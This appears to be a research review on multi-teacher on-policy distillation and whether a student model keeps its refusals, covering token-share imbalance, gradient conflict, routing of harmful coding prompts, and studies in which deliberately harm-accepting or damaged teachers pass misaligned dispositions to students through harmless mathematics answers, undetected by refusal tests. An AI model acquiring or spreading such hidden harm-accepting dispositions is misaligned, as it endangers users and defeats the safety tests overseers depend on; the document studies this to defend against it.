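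Most developers use an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, which can immediately undo a projection. For example, a projected coding gradient of $(-2, 2)$ is at right angles to a safety gradient of $(1, 1)$. If the optimiser halves the coding gradient's second component, it subtracts a multiple of $(-2, 1)$ from the weights, which raises the safety loss. Tian and colleagues say that, after the optimiser's step, their projection guarantees nothing about the loss it is meant to protect.

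The guarantees also weaken as the number of teachers grows. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the best combined loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite and training stops. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad is hard to analyse in general because it has no clear objective at each step, and that it depends on a random order of projections to work well. With ten or twelve teachers, removing a conflict with one can create a conflict with a teacher PCGrad has already handled.

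A safety gradient averages over the harmful prompts in a batch. Suppose that requests about weapons have the gradient $(1, 1)$ and requests about fraud have $(1, -1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$. A coding gradient of $(0, 1.8)$ is at right angles to that average, so it passes the test for conflict. But a gradient descent step on coding lowers the loss on weapons by $1.8\eta$ and raises the loss on fraud by the same amount. The average safety loss doesn't change, so a developer would have to measure refusals for each kind of harm to notice the difference.

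## Do short refusals get too small a share of the training?

A domain's share of the gradient depends partly on the length of its answers. A refusal takes a few sentences, while the solution to a hard programming problem can take thousands of tokens. If every token counts equally in the loss, refusals make up only a tiny part of it. They could then have little effect on the student even if no other domain's gradient opposed theirs.

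### An imbalance in tokens

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, measured this imbalance in SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following, but none for safety, then distilled all three into one student. The teachers and the student started from the same checkpoint. For comparison, they also distilled each teacher into a separate student. The table gives average scores in percent.

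| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| The three teachers | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| Three students, one teacher each | 23.15 | 21.71 | 49.80 | 31.55 |
| Plain MOPD | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Plain MOPD, larger batches | 21.62 | 19.72 | 46.49 | 29.28 |
| Open-MOPD, larger batches | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

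Plain MOPD scored 3.50 points below the single-teacher students on average. More than half of that gap came from instruction following, where it fell short by 6.16 points, compared with 1.89 in mathematics and 2.45 in code. A task-arithmetic merge of the three teachers, which needs no further training, averaged 30.46, higher than plain MOPD.

Instruction following had 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because the student's answers averaged 409 tokens in that domain and about 10,500 in mathematics and code. In the earlier supervised stage, Gao and colleagues had roughly balanced the domains by token count, which took 820,039 instruction-following examples and 93,733 in mathematics. Doing the same during distillation would be impractical, because at these answer lengths instruction following would need about 93% of the prompts to supply a third of the tokens.

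Early in training, the teacher's signal per token was stronger for instruction following than for code or mathematics, but not by enough to make up for instruction following's small share of the tokens. The average size of the signal per token was 0.091 for instruction following, 0.063 for code and 0.019 for mathematics. Multiplying these figures by the token shares gives instruction following only about 2% of the total signal.

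The multi-task student got far less training on instruction following than the single-teacher student did, so the 6.16 points do not measure negative transfer alone. The measurement is also imprecise, because the two instruction-following tests have about 840 prompts between them and each model answered each prompt once. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2 points.

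### Whether the teachers disagreed

Gao and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the teachers contradict each other. For every token in the student's answers, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest log probabilities that the three teachers gave it. The gap averaged 0.126 nats and exceeded 1 nat on only 0.62% of tokens. A gap of 1 nat means that one teacher gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that another did.

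That percentage mostly reflects mathematics and code, which supply 99% of the tokens. In instruction following, the domain that lost the most, 3.9% of tokens exceeded 1 nat, compared with 0.31% in mathematics.

The researchers then dropped the most disputed 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens from the loss, which lowered the average score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points, respectively. In another run, they replaced the routed teacher's signal with the average of all three teachers wherever the three differed by 1 nat or less, which lowered the score by 0.83 points. Dropping the disputed tokens should have helped if disagreement was the main problem, but Gao and colleagues point out that those tokens may also carry domain-specific knowledge. Removing them could therefore hurt the student even if the disagreement was also doing damage.

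This test would be even harder to interpret with a safety teacher. The predictions of a safety teacher and a coding teacher might match on nearly every word of a refusal and differ only on whether to begin one. That is one token in a 150-token reply, or 0.67%, which is about as rare as the disagreements in this experiment. Dropping the 1% of tokens with the most disagreement could therefore remove the ones that teach the student to refuse.

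### Three remedies

Token-share balancing multiplies each domain's loss by the ratio of its target token share to its actual share in the batch. With a target of one third per domain, each instruction-following token gets a weight of about 33, and each mathematics or code token gets about 0.67. This reweighting raised the instruction-following score from 43.64 to 47.53. The mathematics score fell by 0.71 points, and the code score rose by 0.31.

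Equal token shares don't keep the domains' contributions equal, because the teacher's signal weakens faster in some domains than in others as the student catches up. With each domain's token share fixed at a third, instruction following's share of the total signal fell from 48.7% to about 9% within 25 steps. Gao and colleagues' second remedy, gap-following allocation, gives more weight to domains where the signal is still strong, on the view that the student has more left to learn there. When they tried the opposite rule, giving more weight to domains with a weak signal, training collapsed at step 74.

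A larger share of the tokens evidently doesn't guarantee a better score. Adding gap-following allocation raised the instruction-following score again, to 49.50, even though it cut that domain's weighted share of the tokens to about 17% by the end. Code received 55% on average, and its score fell slightly.

The third remedy, reward refresh, corrects outdated signals. Generating answers is slow, so developers often collect a large batch and update the student several times on parts of it. The signal depends on both the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and without a refresh, both are computed before the first update. In the earlier two-token example, a drawn "comply" has an advantage of −3.0. If the first few updates lower the student's probability of complying to the teacher's, the advantage should be zero, but later updates in the batch still use −3.0. Reward refresh recomputes the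 student's probabilities before each update and reuses the teacher's. It added 0.81 points to the average without measurably increasing training time.

With all three remedies, the student recovered 83.4% of the available gain, compared with 35.6% for plain MOPD. The remedies account for only part of the increase, because the final student also trained on batches four times as large, with four updates per batch. Plain MOPD recovered 54% in that setting.

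The results with larger batches also fit the token explanation less well. Balancing token shares and following the gap together added 0.67 points in instruction following, compared with 1.43 in mathematics and 1.35 in code. Refreshing the signal then added 2.42 points in instruction following. If a shortage of tokens were the main problem, balancing should have helped instruction following most, because its answers are the shortest. The differences are small and come from single runs, so they don't refute the explanation.

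### A refusal of 150 tokens

The same arithmetic applies to refusals, although Gao and colleagues did not train on any. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful and draw refusals of 150 tokens, while the other 900 draw answers of 10,500 tokens. Safety then supplies 10% of the prompts but only

$$\frac{100\times150}{100\times150+900\times10{,}500}\approx0.16\%$$

of the tokens.

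Whether this matters depends on how the developer averages the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes the averaging method as a choice most people don't know they are making, because it can come down to one line of code.

If the loss is an average over all tokens in the batch, safety gets 0.16% of the weight. Gao and colleagues' plain MOPD uses this rule, as does *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), an open recipe for models that reason about images and text. The loss in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* instead divides each answer's total by its length before averaging over answers. Every answer then counts equally, so safety gets 10% of the weight, the same as its share of the prompts, and each refusal token counts 70 times as much as a token in a long answer. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes averaging within each category of task and then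 combining the categories using set weights, which lets the developer choose safety's share directly.

Two earlier results are consistent with the averaging rule affecting what the student learns. Ma and colleagues average within each answer, and their student recovered 95% of the available gain in instruction following. Gao and colleagues' plain MOPD student, trained with an average over all tokens, recovered 23%. The experiments also differ in model size, prompts and teachers, so the averaging rule may explain only part of the difference.

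Averaging within each answer largely removes the problem for refusals but introduces another bias. The student in the earlier example complies 40% of the time. If its compliant answers are 1,500 tokens long and its refusals are 150, the opening token of a compliant answer gets a tenth of the weight of a refusal's opening token. Most of the push towards refusing comes from the openings of compliant answers, so the average push drops to about 0.19, from 0.84 if every reply were 150 tokens long.

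Token share is also an imperfect measure of how well the student learns to refuse. If refusals were 1,500 tokens long, safety's share would rise from 0.16% to about 1.6%. But when the loss averages over all tokens, the extra weight would go to the wording of each refusal, and its opening token would count no more than before.

A refusal's share of the training shrinks further when the model reasons before answering. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a 150-token refusal makes up only 7% of the response. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) averages the loss separately over the reasoning and the final answer, then weights the two averages equally. It cites a companion study in which balancing the two gave better results than a plain token average. The best balance for refusals is less clear, because the reasoning may already determine whether the model refuses.

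### Corrections that could overlook a refusal

Some methods for balancing domains could give safety too little weight, because the student and the safety teacher may differ on very few tokens. In the earlier 200-token example, the student complied with 40% of harmful requests yet diverged from its teacher by only 0.0045 nats per token on average. That is well below the signal of 0.019 that Gao and colleagues measured in mathematics early in training. If safety were added to their three domains with a signal of 0.0045, gap-following allocation would cut its weighted share of the tokens from a quarter to about 2.5%.

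*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses another correction, which divides each teacher's token losses by their standard deviation, or by 0.1 if the standard deviation is smaller. Tokens whose scaled loss exceeds 5 contribute no gradient. If the student differs from the teacher only on the opening token of a 150-token reply, by 0.90 nats, the standard deviation is about 0.07. The loss is therefore divided by 0.1, which gives 9, and the student learns nothing from the only token that needs correcting. In practice the other tokens would differ somewhat too, and the opening token would count again if that raised the standard deviation above 0.18.

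### Tests on other models

*Janus-MOPD* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests balancing while distilling teachers for mathematics, science, code, tool use and scientific safety into two students with 4 billion parameters each. Each domain had 10,000 prompts, and the loss was averaged over all tokens. The safety test has 500 multiple-choice questions in which the model must pick the safe option. The table gives accuracy in percent.

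| Model | Qwen3-4B | Safin1-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 50.2 | 52.8 |
| Safety teacher | 62.4 | 74.2 |
| Student of the safety teacher alone | 61.0 | 73.6 |
| Plain MOPD | 59.0 | 71.8 |
| Open-MOPD (slightly modified) | 60.4 | 70.8 |

With plain MOPD, the Qwen student recovered 72% of the available gain and the Safin student 89%. This is direct evidence that a student can learn most of a safety teacher's ability while learning four other subjects. But choosing the safe option on a test is different from refusing a harmful request. The model also reasons step by step before it chooses, so its answers are probably much longer than a refusal.

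The results provide little evidence about balancing. Open-MOPD scored 1.4 points (seven questions) higher than plain MOPD with one student and 1.0 points (five questions) lower with the other, and the standard error is about 3 points. The losses of 2.0 and 1.8 points relative to the single-teacher students are also too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers also retrained the Qwen student with one domain left out each time. Its safety score rose from 59.0 to 61.2 without code, 60.6 without tool use, 60.2 without mathematics and 59.2 without science. Even if these increases were reliable, their cause would be unclear, because leaving out a domain with long answers raises safety's token share but also removes any gradient conflict with that domain and gives the student 25% more safety prompts.

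*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* found that the three remedies slightly lowered the average score when the student started from a merge of its specialists. A reimplementation of Open-MOPD averaged 68.5 with the remedies and 69.0 without them across five domains that combine images and text, none of which was safety. A merged student already has much of each specialist's skill, so it may lose less when one domain gets little weight, which would leave less for balancing to correct.

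### Token share or gradient conflict?

Gao and colleagues' test of disagreement doesn't rule out gradient conflict. They compared the probabilities that different teachers gave to the same token. Gradient conflict depends on how different prompts affect the same weights, so it can occur even when the teachers' probabilities are identical.

Suppose that a student's log-odds of complying are $b$ on harmless prompts and $b+h$ on harmful ones, for weights $b$ and $h$. The teachers all favor answering mathematics questions and refusing harmful requests. Training has to raise $b$ to make the student more likely to answer mathematics questions, but it lowers both $b$ and $h$ to make refusals more likely. The two loss gradients with respect to $(b, h)$ point along $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so their cosine is −0.71. Training can eventually achieve both goals by making $h$ very negative, but until then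 each domain's updates partly undo the other's.

Tian and colleagues measured gradients and found that they often conflicted in the runs where medicine lost its gains. Their method, ROAD MOPD, averages the loss within each answer, then over answers and domains. Their formula for plain MOPD gives every domain equal weight but doesn't specify how to average over tokens. If the plain MOPD runs used the same averaging as ROAD MOPD, giving short answers too little weight can't explain why medicine lost its gains.

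If those runs averaged the loss over all tokens instead, short medical answers could explain part of it. When the student learned medicine with code, or with both code and mathematics, its medical score ended within 0.3 points of where it began, as it would if medicine had almost no weight in the loss. With mathematics alone, however, the medical score fell 1.56 points below its starting level. Low weight can't by itself make a student worse, so something in the mathematics training must have caused the drop, unless the drop was chance. A shortage of tokens alone also wouldn't explain why the instruction-following score in Gao and colleagues' plain MOPD run fell for a while in the middle of training.

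*UP-MOPD* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) also provides evidence of conflict in instruction following itself. Zhu and Jin combined medical and general training, and projected the optimiser's finished step instead of the gradients so that the optimiser could not undo the correction. Late in training, their student scored 2.96 points higher than one trained with plain MOPD on a lenient version of IFEval, one of the two instruction-following tests that Gao and colleagues used. The projection changes a step only if that step would raise one of the domains' losses, so unless the gain was chance, some of the shortfall under plain MOPD must have come from conflict.

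The two causes can combine, because a domain with few tokens contributes a shorter gradient, so even a slight conflict with the other domains can outweigh it. In the example with 150-token refusals, suppose that the average gradient per token has the same length for safety as for everything else. Refusals would then weaken if the cosine between the two gradients fell below about −0.0016 when the loss is averaged over all tokens, or below about −0.11 when it is averaged within each answer.

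Changing the averaging rule might therefore repair damage even if conflict caused it, so a successful repair would not rule out conflict. On present evidence, a small token share is a good explanation for slow learning in a domain with short answers, but conflict better explains why performance in a domain would end up worse than it started.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A developer could separate the two causes by distilling teachers for safety, mathematics and code into one student under four conditions. The table shows the expected results if only one cause applies.

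| Training | Small token share | Gradient conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All teachers, loss averaged over all tokens | Refusals fall short | Refusals fall short |
| Only the safety part of those updates, at the same size | Refusals fall short | Refusals recover |
| All teachers, with any part of a step that raises the safety loss removed | Refusals fall short | Refusals recover |
| All teachers, with safety given 10% of the weight | Refusals recover | Refusals recover at least partly |

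The run with only the safety part of the updates would be the most informative, because it keeps safety's small share while removing all competition from the other teachers. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, rescales gradients, so multiplying the safety loss by a small number would have almost no effect. To keep that share small, the developer would have to save Adam's scaling from the run with all teachers and apply it to the safety gradient alone.

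The developer would measure each student's over-refusal as well as its refusals of harmful requests, because giving safety more weight could increase refusals of every kind. The developer would also need to repeat each run.

The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Gao and colleagues distilled their 3-billion-parameter student on one machine with eight GPUs. Each step took about 1,300 seconds with the larger batches, so 300 steps take about four and a half days. Running each of the four conditions three times would take about eight weeks on one such machine, not counting the training of the teachers.

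## Can a mathematics or coding teacher change how the student treats harmful requests?

A mathematics teacher can weaken the student's refusals indirectly, when its training signal outweighs the safety teacher's. It might also weaken them directly, if its own training made it more willing to help with harmful requests. The student could then copy that willingness along with the mathematics, even though none of the mathematics prompts is harmful.

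### How harmless text could carry a disposition

The distillation loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at every token, including tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as "so" or "therefore". The choice between those words depends on the same weights as everything else the model does, including its disposition, meaning general tendencies in its decisions such as how readily it accepts a risk of harm. Training that shifts a teacher's disposition may also slightly shift its choice of words, and a student can match those words only by changing its own weights.

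Suppose that a model has a weight $a$ for mathematical skill and a weight $b$ for refusing harmful requests, and that the log-odds of two word choices in its mathematical answers are $a+0.2b$ and $a-0.2b$. The teacher's $a$ is 1 higher than the student's, and its $b$ is 2 lower. To match the teacher on both word choices, the student has to copy both weights. With a squared-error loss, and with $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ for the remaining differences, the student minimises

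$$\tfrac12\left[(\Delta a+0.2\,\Delta b)^2+(\Delta a-0.2\,\Delta b)^2\right]=(\Delta a)^2+0.04\,(\Delta b)^2$$

The gap in $b$ therefore closes 25 times more slowly than the gap in $a$. By the time the student has closed 99% of the gap in skill, it has closed 17% of the gap in refusals. This argument assumes that the two models use their weights in the same way, which is most plausible when both were trained from the same checkpoint, as in most MOPD pipelines.

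Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they instructed a teacher to love cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. Students fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes named the cat as their favourite animal.

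Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the added LoRA weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, training on numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt for the test. The two distillation studies described next also used LoRA, so their results may overstate what would happen when a developer trains all the weights.

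### Teachers that weigh harm differently

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a teacher's correct answers to ordinary questions can pass its disposition to students built on other base models. They altered two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, using 22 short scenarios that end at a decision. In one scenario, a system can't stay online without delaying a safety patch. The harm-avoiding continuation is to take the system offline and install the patch, and the harm-accepting one is to leave it online and schedule the patch for later.

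They trained two teachers from each model, one towards the harm-avoiding continuations and the other towards the harm-accepting ones. During training, they pushed the model's internal activations towards the opposite choice, so each teacher had to learn to make its intended choice anyway. A control teacher went through the same procedure with neutral choices, such as metres or feet.

They measured disposition with ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The unaltered Qwen3 teacher avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. For Mistral, the figures were 36.8%, 21.2% and 48.0%. The control teachers did not differ significantly from the unaltered ones.

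The teachers then answered questions in science, mathematics and engineering. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once. They fine-tuned three student models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the correct answers, using a separate copy of each student for each teacher. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the students avoided harm on ManagerBench. The last column is the difference between the students of the two altered teachers, calculated before rounding.

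| Teacher family | Student | Before | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
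| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

All three students of the Qwen3 teachers shifted towards their teacher's disposition. When Tang and Yen retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Granite with two more random seeds, the difference stayed between 17 and 28 points. The Mistral teachers had a weaker effect, and almost none on Granite. Ministral-8B shifted more with the Qwen3 teachers than with the Mistral ones, even though it comes from the same company as Mistral-Small, so a shared developer evidently didn't help.

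The harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher mostly did not make students worse than before distillation. Only Qwen2.5-7B ended lower, by a nonsignificant 4 points. The main damage was that students missed more than half of the gain in harm avoidance that the unaltered teacher produced in all three. But these students began well below the unaltered teacher. An MOPD student begins at the level of the checkpoint its teachers were trained from, so a teacher that had become more accepting of harm would pull it down from there.

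Tang and Yen also ran an on-policy test, which is closer to MOPD. They used the Qwen3 teachers to train Qwen2.5-7B and Granite on 6,943 of the questions. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. Qwen2.5-7B had avoided harm in 34.9% of scenarios before training, so the harm-accepting teacher made it worse. The differences between the two teachers' effects, 7 and 9 points, are about a third of those in the fine-tuned students. But the on-policy runs also used a tenth of the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy training is safer.

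### A shift that refusal tests can miss

The shift on ManagerBench did not extend to refusals. Students of the harm-accepting teachers complied with harmful requests no more consistently than students of the harm-avoiding ones. Tang and Yen conclude that the targeted disposition transfers more reliably than a uniform change in safety. But this result was almost inevitable, because the teachers themselves hardly differed in refusals. On HarmBench, the two altered Qwen3 teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of requests. The experiment therefore can't show whether a teacher that no longer refused harmful requests would pass that behavior on to its student.

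A developer who tests only refusals could overlook a change in disposition. Tang and Yen gave some students further safety training on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher complied with 4.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7.0% for the student of the unaltered teacher, so it was at least as safe judged by refusals. But it avoided harm in only 39.3% of ManagerBench scenarios, compared with 52.1% for the other student.

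Filtering the training text for harmful content wouldn't help either. The two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, and most of those tokens were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the loss, the difference between the students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the difference.

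An MOPD developer could try to leave out such positions too, by comparing a mathematics teacher with the checkpoint it was trained from. But those two models also differ in mathematical skill, so this would discard much of the mathematics the student is meant to learn.

Mixing teachers worked better. When half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers were replaced with the unaltered teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 47.4% of scenarios, about as often as a student of the unaltered teacher alone. Granite needed three quarters of the answers replaced. In MOPD, the other specialists could dilute one bad teacher's influence in the same way, provided that their own dispositions to avoid harm were intact.

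### A damaged teacher from the student's own checkpoint

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to MOPD, because their teacher and student started as the same model. They deliberately damaged the teacher by fine-tuning it on bad answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice. A second language model then judged answers to ordinary questions and counted those that were coherent but unsafe, false or unhelpful. This count measures misaligned answers, not refusals.

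The table shows the percentage of such answers for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four damaged teachers. The broad prompts were harmless questions on 29 subjects, and the mathematics prompts were competition problems.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 6.7 |
| Damaged teachers | 83.3 |
| On-policy student, broad prompts | 67.2 |
| On-policy student, mathematics prompts | 24.5 |

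The student acquired 79% of the difference when trained on broad prompts and 23% when trained on mathematics prompts, although it trained on six times as many mathematics prompts. Without the harmful fine-tuning, the teacher would have been identical to the student and the student would have had nothing to learn from it, so the increase must come from what that fine-tuning changed in the teacher.

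On-policy training might just have increased the frequency of a few bad answers that the student already wrote. Askin and colleagues tested this with another model, Qwen3-14B, by removing misaligned answers before each update, but the student became just as misaligned.

These teachers were far worse than any mathematics specialist is likely to be. The experiment shows that transfer is possible, including through mathematics alone, but a specialist that refuses only slightly less often than before has much less to pass on.

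### Influence outside a teacher's assigned domain

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found that routing fails to limit each teacher's influence to its own subject. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained only on mathematics prompts also improved at code, approaching its teacher's level. When the teacher was worse at science than the student, the student's science score fell below its starting level, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science.

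They then combined two teachers in MOPD. JustRL was stronger at mathematics, and Nemotron was stronger at science, coding and instruction following. In the first runs, JustRL taught mathematics and Nemotron taught science and instruction following. As JustRL received a larger share of the prompts, the student's scores in science, coding and instruction following fell towards JustRL's.

That might only mean that the student saw fewer science prompts, so the researchers swapped the roles and had Nemotron teach mathematics to a second student. The same three scores then rose as the share of mathematics prompts grew. The scores depended on the teacher rather than the subject of the prompts. Neither teacher had received any coding prompts. Mathematics scores changed much less, by about one point across the ratios tested after the swap.

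Teachers influenced the student most when both came from the same base model. In another run, the mathematics teacher came from a different base model, and the student got worse at mathematics as that teacher received more of the prompts. The science teacher was also very good at mathematics and came from the same base model as the student, so the student had been learning mathematics from it through science and instruction-following prompts.

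Li and colleagues did not measure safety. They warn in their ethics statement that developers shouldn't treat routing as a safety boundary, which is a reasonable inference from their results on skills. The same results suggest that a safety teacher's influence might reach coding prompts, which would help preserve refusals.

### Do task specialists lose their refusals?

Teachers trained from the same checkpoint start with the same refusals. If training in mathematics or coding doesn't weaken those refusals, a task teacher has no weakness to pass on, and may even help preserve the student's refusals. The best evidence for this view comes from a 2025 paper by Cho, Song and colleagues. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the usual training for such specialists. The rate of harmful answers fell by an average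 of 3.2 percentage points, whereas it rose by an average of 24.8 points in two models that other teams had fine-tuned on written solutions.

The reinforcement learning average combines results that differ in a way that matters for MOPD. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the largest of the five tests, which uses 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection. "Instruct" models have had instruction tuning, as the checkpoint in an MOPD pipeline would.

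| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 62.6 | 52.6 |
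| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (second algorithm) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The fall comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most prompts to begin with. The rate rose in all three runs that began with an Instruct model. Two of those increases are small enough to be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by 5.8 points, almost four standard errors. That model changed little on the other four tests, which are much smaller.

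Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on their training objective, which penalises drift from the original model. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the original probability of each kind of answer by $e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales, where $g$ is the chance that such an answer is correct and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If correct and incorrect answers are equally safe, this reweighting leaves the safety rate unchanged. But the objective covers only the training prompts. A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in the model's replies to such requests.

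In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training. The finished reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary chat version. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause, because the gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning, when the rates were 8.9% and 3.0%. Training on preferred answers then raised both rates, and reinforcement learning lowered them again. The two versions had different training data, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap to reasoning itself.

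The counter-argument is therefore fairly strong for specialists trained only by reinforcement learning, and weak for those fine-tuned on written solutions. Some pipelines, such as Xiaomi's, contain both kinds.

### Testing the task teachers

A rough calculation suggests how large the inherited loss might be. Suppose a mathematics specialist's rate of harmful answers has risen from 9.9% to 15.7%, as in the 32-billion-parameter model. Suppose also that the loss of refusals passes to the student at the rates Askin and colleagues measured for misaligned answers. The student would then inherit 23% of the increase (1.3 points) through mathematics prompts, or 79% (4.6 points) through broad prompts. If the specialist were a fine-tuned model with a rate of 50.3%, the student would inherit 9 or 32 points. A safety teacher in the same batches would counteract some of this.

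An increase of 1.3 points in the student would be too small to detect with 300 prompts, so a developer is more likely to find the problem in the specialist, where it is several times larger. Developers would need to test each task teacher for safety before distillation and compare it with the first-stage checkpoint. The specialists that teach from the most varied prompts, such as those for general knowledge or conversation, deserve the closest attention. The tests should cover decisions like those in ManagerBench as well as refusals and over-refusal.

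The reasoning setting has to match here too, because Latif and colleagues found that turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points without changing the weights.

A developer who finds a damaged specialist may be able to repair it without any harmful data. When Askin and colleagues trained damaged models on broad, harmless prompts with an undamaged teacher, misaligned answers fell almost to their original level, whether they used on-policy distillation or the other methods. The first-stage checkpoint could serve as that teacher, but it is worse at the specialist's subject, so the developer would have to check how much mathematics or coding ability the specialist still had after the repair.

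## What happens when one prompt calls for both a skill and a refusal?

A task teacher can also weaken refusals by scoring the student's answer to a harmful request that should have gone to the safety teacher. Suppose a coding dataset contains a request for a phone app that secretly forwards someone else's messages. The prompt's domain label is "coding", so the coding teacher scores every token of the student's answer and the safety teacher scores none.

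Gao and colleagues call this arrangement hard routing. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distill What You Trust* that it assumes the label identifies a suitable teacher and that this teacher stays suitable until the end of the answer. They give the example of a prompt that breaks this assumption by asking for a mathematical derivation, a check in code and a particular output format. A student can meet all three requests in one answer, but it can't both write the spying app and refuse to write it.

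Coding datasets may contain few harmful requests. If so, the student gets almost no training from the safety teacher on harmful requests that look like programming, and its refusals have to carry over from the safety dataset. Li, Kong and colleagues' results suggest that some refusals will carry over, but Reflection's finding that alignment behaviour can depend on strong cues in the prompt suggests that others won't.

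A developer could use a classifier to send harmful coding prompts to the safety teacher. Suppose that 250 of 50,000 coding prompts are harmful, and that the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The safety teacher would then get 225 harmful prompts and about 500 harmless ones, and the coding teacher would get the remaining 25 harmful ones. The misrouted harmless prompts do no damage if the safety teacher answers them properly, but if it refuses them, the student learns to refuse harmless coding prompts.

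### One request under three designs

Sun and colleagues write the loss in a form that covers all three ways of using several teachers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_k w_{k,t}\,D_{k,t}\right]$$

Here $D_{k,t}$ is the reverse KL between the student and teacher $k$ at position $t$, and the weights $w_{k,t}$ sum to 1 at each position. Hard routing gives one teacher a weight of 1 throughout the answer, a plain average gives every teacher the same weight, and token-by-token methods recompute the weights at each position.

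For a single position, the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities are proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{w_k}$. If the only choices are "refuse" and "comply", the student's log-odds of refusing are then the weighted average of the teachers' log-odds.

Suppose, as before, the student refuses the request for the app with probability 0.60, the safety teacher with probability 0.98, and a coding teacher with probability 0.40. The table shows how often the student would refuse if it fitted each loss perfectly on this prompt. The last column adds eight more task teachers that also refuse with probability 0.40.

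| Design | Safety teacher and one coding teacher | Safety teacher and nine task teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding teacher alone (hard routing) | 40% | 40% |
| Average of the losses | 85% | 51% |
| Average of the teachers' probabilities | 69% | 46% |
| Weights recomputed at each token | 98% | 98% |

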